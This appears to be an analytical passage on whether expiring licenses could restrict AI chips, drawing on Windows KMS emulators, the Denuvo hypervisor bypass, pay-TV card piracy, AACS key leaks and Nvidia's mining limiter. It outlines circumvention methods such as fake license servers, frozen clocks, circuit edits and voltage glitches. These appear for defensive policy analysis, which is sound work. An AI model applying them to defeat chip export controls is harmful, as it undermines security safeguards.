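Requiring renewal did little to stop unauthorised use when a computer could not tell whether the licence issuer was genuine or the date was correct. Microsoft's licensing system for large customers requires renewal at least every 180 days, but people have written imitation servers that grant the renewals. In spring 2026, a few PC games reportedly began to need a new token every two weeks, and pirates said they got around this by holding the clock at an earlier date. Sony says its 30-day timer, which alarmed PlayStation owners that spring, needs only one renewal.

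These systems protect software on ordinary computers and consoles, so they are an imperfect guide to AI chips. But attackers have had an incentive to defeat them, whereas nobody has yet attacked a working chip license.

### Windows volume activation

Microsoft's Key Management Service (KMS) lets a company with hundreds of Windows computers activate them through one computer on its network, the KMS host, instead of activating each one with Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Explore Windows activation*, an administrator installs a special key on the host and activates the host with Microsoft over the internet or by phone. The other computers, called clients, then get their activations from the host.

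Each activation lasts 180 days, but clients try to renew every seven days by default. According to Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery for Volume Activation*, every successful renewal restarts the 180 days. A client therefore has about 25 chances to renew before its activation lapses, and a host could be down for more than five months before computers that had renewed the previous week lost their activation.

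Enough computers must also contact the host. It counts the unique IDs of those that have contacted it in the last 30 days and includes the count in its reply. An ordinary Windows client activates only if the count is at least 25, while servers and the volume editions of Office need at least five. This presumably stops a household with two computers from using a company's KMS key. But the client gets the count only from the host, so a fake host can defeat the rule by reporting a high enough number.

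KMS clients usually find their host through the network's directory of names and addresses, which the customer controls. Microsoft notes that they also come with a generic key, which makes a computer a KMS client. Microsoft publishes these keys, so having one doesn't show whether the owner has paid.

Programmers have written software that imitates a KMS host. The documentation for one such program, py-kms, advises users to keep the server reachable because clients still have to renew at least every 180 days, or every 30 to 45 days for some consumer products. An imitation host therefore leaves the expiry date in place and grants the renewals itself, so the user has to keep a small program running somewhere on the network but does not have to break the protection again when an activation runs out.

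It is unclear how many people use imitation hosts, but one that works is enough to show the weakness. A client can check a host only by its reply. If a programmer can work out how to produce an acceptable reply by studying the client or the host software, anyone with the resulting program can do the same. py-kms could not work if Windows required a fresh signature that only Microsoft could make.

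Microsoft could not easily have required one without changing how KMS works. The host has to answer clients from inside the customer's building without contacting Microsoft each time, so the customer has whatever the host uses to produce its replies.

The issuer of an AI chip license would keep the signing key. A server in the data center could store and deliver licenses but not create them, so a fake server could only withhold genuine licenses or replay old ones. The chip's counters or nonces are meant to reject the old ones.

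An issuer could lose this advantage by making renewal more convenient. Petrie's 2025 design needs new licenses every time a chip powers on, so the operator of a large data center might ask for a machine on site that can sign them immediately. If that machine contained a signing key, the issuer would be in much the same position as Microsoft, because the customer would control the license server that was supposed to restrict it.

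Tamper-resistant hardware could make the key hard to extract, but the owner might not need to extract it if the machine would sign licenses for any chip. The issuer would have to give the machine a list of approved chips and a limit on how much it could grant, and renew that limit from outside. The data center would then need fewer exchanges with the issuer but would not have an unlimited supply of licenses.

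### How pirates got past Denuvo

Denuvo is software that publishers add to PC games to delay piracy. Its Austrian maker, also called Denuvo, belongs to Irdeto. Even a few weeks' delay can be worth paying for, because publishers make most of a game's sales soon after its release.

A game with Denuvo normally connects to the internet when a player first launches it and stores a token for that computer. The token works until the player makes a significant change to the hardware or software. Some players can therefore stay offline for months, which makes the check more like a one-time activation than an expiring license.

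Pirates traditionally defeated Denuvo with a crack, an altered copy of the game's program that removes or disables Denuvo's checks. Finding all the checks in one game could take months. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* distinguishes cracks from bypasses, which leave the game mostly intact and get around the checks from outside.

In late 2025, the groups DenuvOwO and MKDev developed a way to bypass Denuvo using a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system. Their hypervisor intercepts instructions that Denuvo sends to the processor and returns false data. Denuvo's checks still run, but they pass because they receive the answers they would get on a properly licensed computer.

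The bypass took much less work than a crack. TorrentFreak reported in March 2026 that pirates were playing some new games within hours of release, when they used to wait weeks. *Resident Evil Requiem* was an early example, and the method also worked on older games that had long gone uncracked.

Using the bypass carried a serious security risk. Users had to turn off Windows features that protect against malicious software, then give an anonymous group's program almost complete control of their computer. The bypass was also less stable on Intel processors than on AMD ones. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games for easier downloading, refused to distribute releases that used the bypass until its developers reduced the number of protections users had to disable.

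Irdeto said it was working on updated versions of its protection for the affected games. FitGirl suggested that Irdeto might switch to daily license checks, but thought these would annoy paying players and that pirates might bypass them too.

By late April, pirates were claiming to have cracked or bypassed every single-player game that used Denuvo, apart from virtual-reality titles. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* reported the claim, though its headline uses "cracked" for both methods. Most of the games seem to have been bypassed. Denuvo's checks were still running in those games, so Irdeto and the publishers could still require something new from the player's computer.

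### Two-week tokens and a stopped clock

Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* reported on 27 April that some games from the publisher 2K now needed a new token every 14 days. It credited the discovery to Andreh, one of the bypass's developers. The affected games were reportedly *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. Once a token expired, the game would not start until the player went online and got another.

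Tom's Hardware claimed that the bypass could not get around the need for a new token. The token has to come from Denuvo's servers, which pirates do not control, so a program on the player's computer could not imitate the exchange. Pirates would need a full crack that removed the code requesting the token. VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM, 2K and Denuvo reportedly add* repeated the claim without testing it independently.

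A Reddit user who claimed to represent DenuvOwO soon disputed this, saying the group had already updated its releases of the three games and *TopSpin 2K25* to give each game a false date on which an old token was still valid.

The two accounts are compatible, because Tom's Hardware was describing the difficulty of forging a new token, while the Reddit user said that the pirates did not need one. Suppose Denuvo's server issues a genuine token on 1 May that is valid until 15 May. If the bypass gives the game a date of 10 May every time it starts, the token will always appear valid. Stronger cryptography would not prevent this, because the token's signature would be genuine.

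The pirates' account is technically plausible, because their bypass already supplied false information about the processor and a false date is a fairly small addition. But the account comes from an anonymous user whose connection to the group is unconfirmed, and no outlet appears to have tested it. Denuvo might also be able to detect a false date, for example by comparing several sources of time.

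Later events offer only weak evidence. PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов*, from August 2026, reported that *NBA 2K27* was the first game in its series in several years to come out without Denuvo. In October, PlayGround.ru's *Take-Two удалила защиту Denuvo из PGA TOUR 2K25* reported that 2K's parent company had removed Denuvo from its golf game. A publisher that found the two-week tokens effective would have had some reason to keep using them, but it might still have dropped Denuvo because of its price or players' complaints. Both reports also come from a single Russian games site.

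If the pirates were telling the truth, the tokens did almost the opposite of what their designers wanted. A paying customer who plays offline has to connect about 26 times a year, while a pirate has to install only one updated release, which then supplies the false date whenever the game starts. The bypass's developers have to solve the expiry problem only once, even though the tokens keep expiring.

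Shortening the token's life would not fix this. A one-day token lasts as long as a 14-day token on a computer where the date never changes. The publisher could require a live reply from its server every time the game starts, and use a nonce to prevent replay, but then nobody could play offline. Even that might fail if a bypass could make the game repeat a nonce and then replay the old reply.

Where a license check runs matters as much as how long the license lasts. Denuvo runs on a general-purpose computer, whose owner can install other software beneath it. Designs in which an AI chip checks its own license, in firmware or circuits, are meant to prevent the owner from running software beneath the check.

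A weaker design might put the check in the driver, the software through which a server's main processor controls the AI chip. This would be easier to introduce because the chip would not have to change. But the server's owner could put a hypervisor beneath the driver and use it to feed the driver false data, much as DenuvOwO did with games.

Petrie's licenses also run out after a certain amount of work, so a false date would not extend them. The nearest equivalent would be to freeze the meter that counts the work. If an attacker found a way to do this in software on thousands of chips, one license could keep each chip running for as long as the method worked and the chip stayed on. A shorter license term would then add no protection, because the chips would never use up their current allowance.

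### The lawsuit and DenuvOwO's closure

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 in a federal court in California, accusing them of illegally circumventing its protection on 26 games. Van der Sar wrote in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that this seemed to be the company's first US lawsuit against a cracker. Denuvo asked for damages and an order that would also cover unreleased games.

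voices38 makes traditional cracks, not hypervisor bypasses. These patch Denuvo's checks in the game itself, so players can leave their Windows security features on. One of the 26 games in the complaint comes from 2K, but none of the four games in the dispute over 14-day tokens is on the list. The lawsuit therefore does not help to settle whether pirates had beaten the tokens.

DenuvOwO reportedly disbanded a few weeks later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands*, a source close to the piracy scene thought the lawsuit was probably the reason. VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker* says the group had reportedly cited the case as a concern. A forum where many of the group's releases first appeared also removed its links to them and banned some members.

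The closure matters more for future games than for existing ones. If Denuvo changes its protection, someone has to update the bypass, and legal pressure can make that person harder to find. But copies that already work do not stop working when the bypass's developers leave. Tom's Hardware expected others to reproduce the bypass fairly easily, because the group had built it with common open-source tools.

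Legal pressure had not stopped traditional cracks by November. Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that court-approved requests to three online platforms had not revealed the cracker's name. Discord held almost no information about the account, and Reddit refused to provide any data. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, supplied records for seven accounts, but their billing and login data pointed to several countries. Denuvo asked the court for 90 more days to find the cracker, who had released another game days earlier.

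An issuer of chip licenses could expect mixed results from similar lawsuits. Pirates want a large audience, so they depend on public forums and platforms that courts can reach. A smuggling network that could unlock AI chips would have no reason to advertise it. But it would have valuable equipment that stays in one place and uses a lot of electricity, and such equipment is harder to hide than an online account.

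### Sony's 30-day timer

In April 2026, PlayStation owners noticed a 30-day countdown on games they had recently bought from Sony's online store. Many concluded that they would have to connect their consoles to the internet every month or lose access to the games. According to Maruccia's *Sony's latest PlayStation DRM policy is causing widespread confusion*, Sony's support chatbot added to the alarm by confirming that newly purchased games would need periodic checks.

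Owners had reason to take the reports seriously. In 2013, Microsoft had announced daily online checks for its Xbox One console, then abandoned them after a strong public reaction. A permanent requirement to renew would also have made downloaded games depend on servers that Sony might one day shut down.

Sony denied that it was introducing monthly checks. It said a console needed to go online only once after each purchase, to confirm the license. Engadget's *Sony says your PlayStation won't check for game licenses every 30 days* reported that buyers would then have a perpetual license, but that Sony had not explained the purpose of the timer.

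Players had meanwhile worked out some of the details through their own tests, which indy100's *Sony shares statement on PlayStation Store digital license checks* described. A new game came with a temporary license for 30 days of offline play. From the 15th day after purchase, the console could replace this with a permanent license the next time the owner signed in. If the owner did not connect within the 30 days, the game would not run offline until they did, at which point they would also receive the permanent license.

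Sony may have introduced the temporary licenses to stop refund abuse. It allows refunds for 14 days if the buyer has not started downloading the game. A forum user quoted in VGC's *PlayStation finally explains 30-day timer for digital games* thought that pirates had been buying games, copying the permanent licenses with hacked PlayStation 4 consoles, and then asking for refunds. Under the new system, they could copy only a temporary license until it was too late for a refund. Sony has not confirmed this, but it fits the switch on the 15th day well.

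If the theory is correct, Sony used expiry to deal with a short period of uncertainty. Once the refund period ends, Sony knows the customer has paid, so it no longer needs a time limit. Someone with a hacked console could presumably still copy the permanent license, but only after buying the game.

The issuer of an AI chip's license would not reach a similar point where its uncertainty ended. A short first license could help confirm that the chip had arrived at its approved destination. But the buyer could still resell the chip to a smuggler a year later, and a permanent license would not prevent that.

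As with NVIDIA's software licenses, a wrong clock can lock out honest owners. Maruccia recalled an earlier PlayStation 4 problem in which a dead clock battery could keep the console from tracking time correctly and interfere with its license checks, so games people had paid for might not start.

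## What happened when pay television and Blu-ray could change their keys?

Pay-television companies and film studios could cut off pirates by changing the keys, and one evening in 2001 a satellite company disabled thousands of pirate cards. The pirates recovered each time, but they had to keep supplying customers with new keys or repaired equipment. This made piracy an ongoing service, which the companies could trace and interrupt.

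An expiring chip license would put attackers in a similar position, provided that they still needed something new from the issuer.

### How pay-television keys work

A satellite sends the same signal to every home in range, so the operator scrambles it and gives subscribers a way to unscramble it. *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems* (Roelse, 2013) describes how this works under the widely used DVB standard. Roelse worked for Irdeto, the company that now owns Denuvo.

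Pay television scrambles the picture with a key, called a control word, that typically changes every 5 to 10 seconds. The operator broadcasts each new control word in encrypted form. A subscriber's smart card, which contains a small computer, recovers the control word and passes it to the chip in the set-top box that unscrambles the picture. The card does this only if the operator has sent it a separate message authorising it for that programme. To end a subscription, the operator stops authorising the card, much as the issuer of a chip license would refuse to renew it.

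However, the operator can't encrypt every control word separately for every subscriber, because the messages would take up too much of the broadcast. Sending each of ten million subscribers a 16-byte message every ten seconds would need 128 megabits a second, many times more than a television channel uses. Groups of authorised cards therefore share a key, and all recover the same control word.

A set-top box may also have no way to send messages back to a satellite. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal, the US satellite broadcaster DirecTV could not tell whether someone was using a hacked card. The issuer of a chip license would at least know who was requesting another one.

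### DirecTV's attack on pirate cards

In the late 1990s, pirates reprogrammed DirecTV's "H" smart cards to unlock every channel, including pay-per-view films. Much of the research behind the hacks took place in Canada, where DirecTV had no license to operate and selling hacked cards was not a crime. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) reconstructs the company's response, mostly from pirate sources.

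DirecTV could reprogram its cards through the satellite signal. It first broadcast a program that damaged the software on any card with altered code. Pirates then made their cards read-only so that DirecTV could no longer change them.

DirecTV then sent a few bytes of data to all H cards and reprogrammed its receivers to reject any card without them. To keep watching, pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again. By November 2000, DirecTV had made 63 of these updates, and the pirates had realised that the bytes were pieces of a program that could disable their cards.

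On Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent a command that triggered a program on pirates' access cards. The program wrote an endless loop into the cards' write-once memory, where nobody could overwrite it. Pirates called the day Black Sunday. The Register reported that thousands of cards were destroyed, while the Los Angeles Business Journal reported hundreds of thousands. Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* quotes a company spokesman calling the operation "by far our most successful effort".

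This was more like a remote off-switch than an expired license, and a shutdown order would not reach an AI chip running offline. But DirecTV got its program onto the cards by requiring viewers to accept each update to keep watching, and a license issuer could similarly require new firmware before each renewal.

The success did not last. The attack reportedly did not affect pirates who used a PC to imitate a smart card, and hacked versions of DirecTV's newer "HU" card were already on sale. Dozens of websites soon offered workarounds, according to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*, and another DirecTV spokesman conceded that disabling cards was "a short-term solution".

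### Piracy by subscription

*DIRECTV, Inc. v. William Turner* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2006) lists what one customer paid to keep up with these countermeasures. Turner bought several devices designed to repair pirate cards that DirecTV had disabled. He paid $165 for one in September 2000, $129 for another in April 2001 (eleven weeks after Black Sunday), and $114 for a third in November 2001.

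He later subscribed to pirate software support for the HU card, paying $24 for three months and then $69 for a year when the first contract was about to run out.

DirecTV had made piracy less convenient, but it was still cheap. His purchases with a recorded price add up to $501. The support contracts cost $6 to $8 a month. The court estimated that DirecTV would have charged him $200 to $300 a month, or $6,000 to $9,000 over the same thirty months.

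Piracy was cheap because thousands of people shared the cost of each new fix. One website where pirates exchanged information had more than 100,000 members. An attacker with 100,000 locked AI chips could similarly spread the cost of a software unlocking method across all of them, even if it needed updating every few weeks.

Sellers of card equipment ran continuing businesses, which also left records. DirecTV raided sellers for their customer lists, then sent more than 170,000 demand letters and filed over 24,000 lawsuits, according to *Satellite TV Giant Will No Longer Prosecute Users for Mere Possession* from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF objected that DirecTV had made little effort to separate pirates from people with lawful uses for the equipment.

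The Department of Justice reported that undercover US agents, with DirecTV's cooperation, sold 3,577 pirate cards before June 1999. DirecTV disabled the cards the next month.

### Replacing the cards

DirecTV could also replace its customers' cards. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reported a plan to send out more than 15 million new cards over six months, the fourth generation since 1994. The company set up a channel to show customers how to change them. In its annual *Form 10-K* filing for 2003, DIRECTV Holdings said it expected to finish the replacement by mid-2004.

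Once every paying customer has a new card, an operator can stop sending keys that the old cards can use. Hacked old cards then stop working, and so do computer programs that imitate them.

EchoStar, the company behind DirecTV's rival Dish Network, said it spent $93 million replacing more than 9 million cards, or about $10 a card, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*. That report dates the replacement to 2003, but Next TV's *NDS, Dish Urged to Settle Up* dates it to 2004 and 2005.

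EchoStar blamed NDS, which supplied DirecTV's card technology, for the spread of information about hacking EchoStar's cards. It asked for $94.6 million in damages, and the judge awarded $45.69, Courthouse News reported. So EchoStar paid almost the whole cost of the card swap itself.

The new cards do not seem to have ended piracy. In 2011, a judge found that a company called Viewtech had sold more than a million satellite boxes designed to break Dish Network's protection, according to Satellite Today's *EchoStar, Dish Network Win Two Key Court Decisions in Ongoing Lawsuits* (2011). At the legal minimum of $200 per box, the damages would exceed $200 million.

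Television operators could at least make repairs for about $10 each because their security was on a removable card. Most designs for AI chip licenses put the security inside the chip, so replacing the security hardware would mean replacing the chip.

### Card sharing

Pirates can also use a genuine smart card without tampering with it, through card sharing. One person pays for a subscription and uses the card to recover each control word. A server then sends the control words over the internet to other people's set-top boxes, which already receive the scrambled broadcast by satellite and need only these keys to unscramble it. Farncombe, a consultancy, wrote that always-on home internet made card sharing a worse problem.

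The server has to run constantly, because a channel that changes its control word every 5 to 10 seconds needs between 8,640 and 17,280 of them a day. If the server stops, its customers lose their picture within seconds. They also lose it if the operator identifies the card behind the server and withdraws its authorisation, unless the pirates have another card ready.

One defence encrypts the control word with a pairing key specific to the chip in the subscriber's box, so other boxes can't use the message. But Rambus' *Protecting Pay TV with CryptoFirewall Security Cores* (2015) shows how pirates can extract the pairing key from one box by analysing the chip's power consumption. They can then decrypt the control words and share them as before. Pirates can choose which type of box to attack, so presumably they look for the weakest. Rambus was selling a competing product, but the flaw it describes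 follows from the design, because the pairing key protects the control word only on its way to the chip, and every subscriber's chip ends up with the same control word.

Roelse's protocol tries to stop ordinary boxes from using a shared control word. The chip calculates the control word for itself:

K = h(r, P)

Here K is the control word, r is a secret random number, P is the operator's public key and h is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The operator sends each chip r encrypted with that chip's long-term key, and the chip accepts a long-term key only if the operator has signed it. Someone who knows K can't work out r, and even someone who knows r can't prepare a message that another chip would accept.

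Pirates could still use boxes with illegal unscrambling chips, but Roelse expects licensing rules and the secrecy of the scrambling method to make those chips hard to produce. Roelse also says that tying messages to individual chips helps operators identify the chips pirates get control words from. The protocol became part of a European standard.

### How AACS excludes a player

High-definition discs are harder to protect through renewal because studios can't change a disc after selling it. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs and their former rival, HD DVD, instead changes the keys on new releases. Princeton CITP's *AACS*, part of a blog series, explains how.

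Each player contains secret device keys, which it uses to calculate a larger set of processing keys. A disc carries several encrypted copies of the title key that unlocks its film, and each copy needs a different processing key. The player finds a copy it can decrypt, then uses the title key to decrypt the film.

If attackers extract a player's keys, the central authority can have new discs made that those keys can't decrypt. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the official specification, arranges the possible players in a tree, so a disc can exclude a few players without carrying a separate entry for each player it still allows. Because each player can have its own device keys, the authority can exclude one without affecting identical players in other homes. The excluded player's keys can still be used to decrypt and copy every older disc.

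The designers also expected attackers to keep their device keys secret and let others use them, for money or for free. A website could invite people to upload the encrypted data from a disc and send back the title key. To trace the player behind the site, the authority could upload fake data that only half of all players could decrypt. The site's response would rule out about half of the possible players, and the authority could repeat the test on the rest. In the simplest case, 30 tests would find one player among a billion. A site that used keys from several players, or recognised fake data, would be harder to trace. Attackers could also restrict the service to people they trusted.

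### The 2007 leaks

The authority at first planned to update keys every 18 months, according to CDRinfo, but attackers gave it much less time. Around the end of 2006, they began unlocking individual films with title keys extracted from player programs on PCs.

In February 2007, someone using the name Arnezami posted a processing key. It should have been of limited use, but Princeton CITP reported that it apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market because of an odd choice of keys for the early discs. The authority tried to get websites to take the key down, but Felten (2007) observed in *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* that it was by then all over the web.

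Immediately excluding the compromised PC programs would have stopped paying customers from playing new discs, so in April 2007 the authority arranged for software makers to issue free updates with new keys. According to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), new keys were easy to issue, but the updates took months because the makers also had to restructure their programs to keep attackers from repeating the same analysis. The studios reportedly postponed some films while they waited. Players that connected directly to a television were unaffected, according to Fox News' *Cracked High-Def DVD Keys Revoked* (2015), a repost of a report from that month.

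The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May. The authority had to give manufacturers 90 days' notice before excluding their keys, which caused much of the delay. Customers who got the discs early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked.

On 17 May, five days before the release, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program to handle the new discs. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had excluded all the others, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007). The authority could identify the player by studying SlySoft's program, but would then have to give another 90 days' notice. HITB's *Latest AACS Processing Key released* (2007) reported that a processing key for the new discs was also public by the end of the month.

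For years, the authority kept revoking keys and attackers regularly extracted new ones, sometimes from software updates, according to Chaos Computer Club's *Full AACSess*, the description of a hacker conference talk.

The authority eventually introduced a second version of AACS for 4K discs. On PCs, it allowed playback only through the program PowerDVD, on certain Intel processors with SGX, a protected area meant to hide secrets even from the computer's owner. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports that PowerDVD still accepted processors with known security flaws, because requiring every customer to update their computer's low-level software was impractical. The paper also describes how researchers extracted attestation keys from an outdated machine.

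An issuer of AI chip licenses could face the same pressure. Attestation might reveal that thousands of chips had outdated firmware, but knowing this would help little if the issuer renewed their licenses anyway to avoid disrupting lawful businesses.

### How fast each side has to move

Another post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series presents a simple mathematical model of the contest. It assumes that protection is most valuable when a disc comes out and that its value then declines exponentially over a typical period L. Attackers need an average time C to extract keys from another player. If both sides follow their best strategy, the share of the protection's value that the studios keep is roughly:

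C / (C + L)

If L is twelve weeks, the studios keep about 20% of the value when attackers need three weeks (C) and 75% when they need 36. Princeton CITP lacked good data but guessed that C would be weeks and L months, which would be bad for the studios.

A similar calculation works for AI chips if the issuer can close each break. Suppose attackers need 60 days to find each new way past the license check, and each one works for 30 days before the issuer closes it. The chips would be locked two-thirds of the time, so a training run that normally takes 90 days would take about nine months. That could be a serious setback for a developer racing others.

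But the calculation assumes that attackers start looking for a new method only after they lose the old one. SlySoft already had a key in reserve. An attacker with several unused methods could switch to the next as soon as one failed.

### What would be different for AI chips

Card sharing works because a control word is useful to every viewer of a channel. A license for an AI chip works on only one chip, so sharing it would achieve nothing as long as the other chips' license checks still worked. The closest equivalent to a pairing-key attack would be copying one chip's identity onto others, which could work only in designs without nonces.

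The owner of licensed chips could still run computations remotely for a customer whom the issuer had refused. This would be harder to do on a large scale than card sharing, because each computation occupies a chip and uses up some of its allowance, while one control word can serve a thousand viewers as easily as one. An unusually high number of renewal requests might also expose the owner.

Chip issuers could also respond faster than the film studios did, because they would not need to manufacture and ship new discs. Once an issuer identified a chip in the wrong hands, it could refuse the next license immediately. The owner could still use any remaining allowance or stored licenses, just as an excluded player can still decrypt old discs, but the allowance and licenses would eventually run out.

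Pay television had the strongest form of key renewal because a pirate's set-top box needs a new control word, the key that decrypts the broadcast, every few seconds. AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, was weaker because attackers needed new keys only for new discs. In both cases, companies kept some control because pirates continued to want new material, which the companies encrypted. An AI chip needs nothing from the license issuer except permission to run, and removing the license check would end that need.

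## Can the license check itself be removed for good?

In principle, an attacker could remove the license check for good. An expired license stops a chip only if the chip still checks it, so an attacker who disables the check once never has to renew that chip's license again, however short the license term.

The damage from removing the check depends on how many chips an attacker can unlock with the same work. If the check runs in firmware, a single flaw could unlock every chip of that design. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to prevent this by putting thousands of separate checks on each chip. But nobody is known to have built such a chip, and a mistake common to all the checks could let an attacker defeat them together.

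### Breaking a design and breaking a chip

An attacker would break the design by finding a bug that lets a short program switch off the license check. A skilled team might need a year to find the bug, but anyone could then run the program on 100,000 chips with almost no effort per chip.

Other attacks require work on each chip. For example, attackers could edit a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam (FIB), a narrow stream of charged particles. They could share instructions on where to cut, but somebody would still have to edit every chip. An edited chip would probably stay unlocked for as long as it worked.

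Permanent edits are valuable because unlocked chips accumulate. A laboratory that permanently unlocked 20 chips a day would have 10,000 running after 500 days. If each unlock lasted only 30 days, the laboratory could never keep more than about 600 chips running, because after the first 30 days it would spend all its time unlocking the same ones again.

Some attacks on single chips are temporary. In a voltage glitch, the attacker briefly disturbs the power supply so that a circuit makes a mistake, such as accepting a false license. The chip gets the allowance in that license, but the check remains, so the attacker has to repeat the glitch when the allowance runs out. Expiry therefore helps against a glitch, but not against an edit that permanently removes the check. It helps less if the attacker can attach to each chip a cheap device that repeats the glitch automatically.

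Rohlf (2024) criticised hardware controls for AI soon after the first license proposals appeared, and compared them to DRM. He argues that attackers' costs must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips they unlock. A design with a memory error that let attackers run their own code would fail this test, because the same attack would work on every chip. A design would do better if attackers had to use custom equipment to extract a different secret key from each chip.

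Rohlf is also not very reassured by the good security record of the Secure Enclave, a protected processor in Apple's iPhones. He expects anyone trying to defeat export controls to spend far more than people spend on unlocking phones, and to find whatever flaws exist.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

The closest real case is a restriction that Nvidia put on some of its graphics cards in 2021. People were buying the cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people to have their computers guess at a mathematical puzzle. Each guess is called a hash, so miners measured a card's speed in millions of hashes a second (MH/s).

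NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that drivers for the RTX 3060, due out on 25 February 2021, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes the limiter as a combination of changes to the hardware, the driver and the BIOS (the card's start-up firmware). Owners had no license to renew, but like a license check, the limiter had to keep working for as long as the card was in use.

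Nvidia itself broke the limiter in less than three weeks by releasing a test driver that lacked part of the code. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported on 16 March that cards accepted driver 470.05 because it had Nvidia's genuine signature. Casas, in *NVIDIA Confirms 470.05 Driver Enabled Mining on GeForce RTX 3060*, reported that the driver let an RTX 3060 mine at its full speed of nearly 50 MH/s. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes a company spokesman who said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

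Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already online. As Smith pointed out, the driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. The break was only partial, because some of the limiter's other checks still worked. In addition, the driver ran on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux.

In May 2021, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that Nvidia would also limit the mining speed of newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Miners had a partial workaround within three months. On 15 August, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* reported that a mining program had raised limited cards from 50% of their full speed to 68–70%. Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* estimated that an RTX 3060 Ti could now reach 41 MH/s, compared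 with about 30 under the limiter and about 60 before Nvidia introduced it.

Another program used the remaining 30% of a card's capacity to mine a second currency at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*.

On 7 May 2022, the mining software company NiceHash announced that its program could completely remove the limiter on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware tested the program on an RTX 3080 Ti and measured 108 to 110 MH/s, up from 77. The earlier figure probably included a partial workaround, since it is about 70% of the new speed. The website Benchmark.pl independently confirmed the unlock, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*.

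NiceHash's program did not work at first on the RTX 3050 or the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a newer version of the limiter. The company later raised these cards from about 50% of full speed to 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Nvidia could have tried to block the unlock on older cards with a new driver, but their owners could have kept the old driver.

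The accidentally released driver is probably the most useful warning for chip licenses. A chip's secure boot can confirm that the manufacturer signed the firmware, but not that the firmware contains a license check. If a chipmaker mistakenly signed and released a development version without the check, every compatible chip would accept it and could then run without a license. A chipmaker could reduce this risk by signing development firmware with a separate key that only its own test chips accept.

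The workarounds for Nvidia's limiter are weaker evidence, because the limiter had to slow down mining while leaving games at full speed, so miners could look for ways to disguise their work. A license check doesn't have to detect what a chip is doing. However, attackers would have more reason to spend money on unlocking AI chips. Smith estimated that an unlocked RTX 3060 earned its owner only about $5 a day.

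### Thousands of checks on one chip

In Petrie's 2025 design, each of the thousands of security blocks that check licenses also does a simple job the chip needs for ordinary work. One block might add numbers. Another might route data packets by reading the first digit of each packet's address and sending the packet left for a 0 or right for a 1. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that job.

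Cutting a block out of the chip therefore doesn't help an attacker, because the chip would also lose the block's normal function. The attacker has to defeat the check while leaving the adder or switch working. Petrie would make this harder by placing the transistors for the check beside those for the adder or switch, so that an edit to one might damage the other. He adds that the smallest features on current AI chips are too fine for most common FIB tools, and that each block could have several copies of its allowance counter.

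The blocks would take up little space. Most of each block is a circuit for checking signatures, and Petrie cites a published version that needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that comes to 36,000, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

An attacker who wanted to unlock 10,000 chips, each with 10,000 blocks to edit, would have to make at least 100 million edits. If each edit took ten minutes, a single machine would need about 1,900 years.

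Each edit would also have to succeed. Suppose an attacker can remove the check from a block without damage 99.9% of the time, and the chip is useless if even one attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure makes another no more or less likely, the chance of success on all 10,000 blocks is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

The attacker would succeed on about 0.005% of chips, or one in 22,000. An attacker who tried 10,000 chips would probably not get a single working one. To have an even chance with each chip, the attacker would need to succeed on 99.993% of the blocks.

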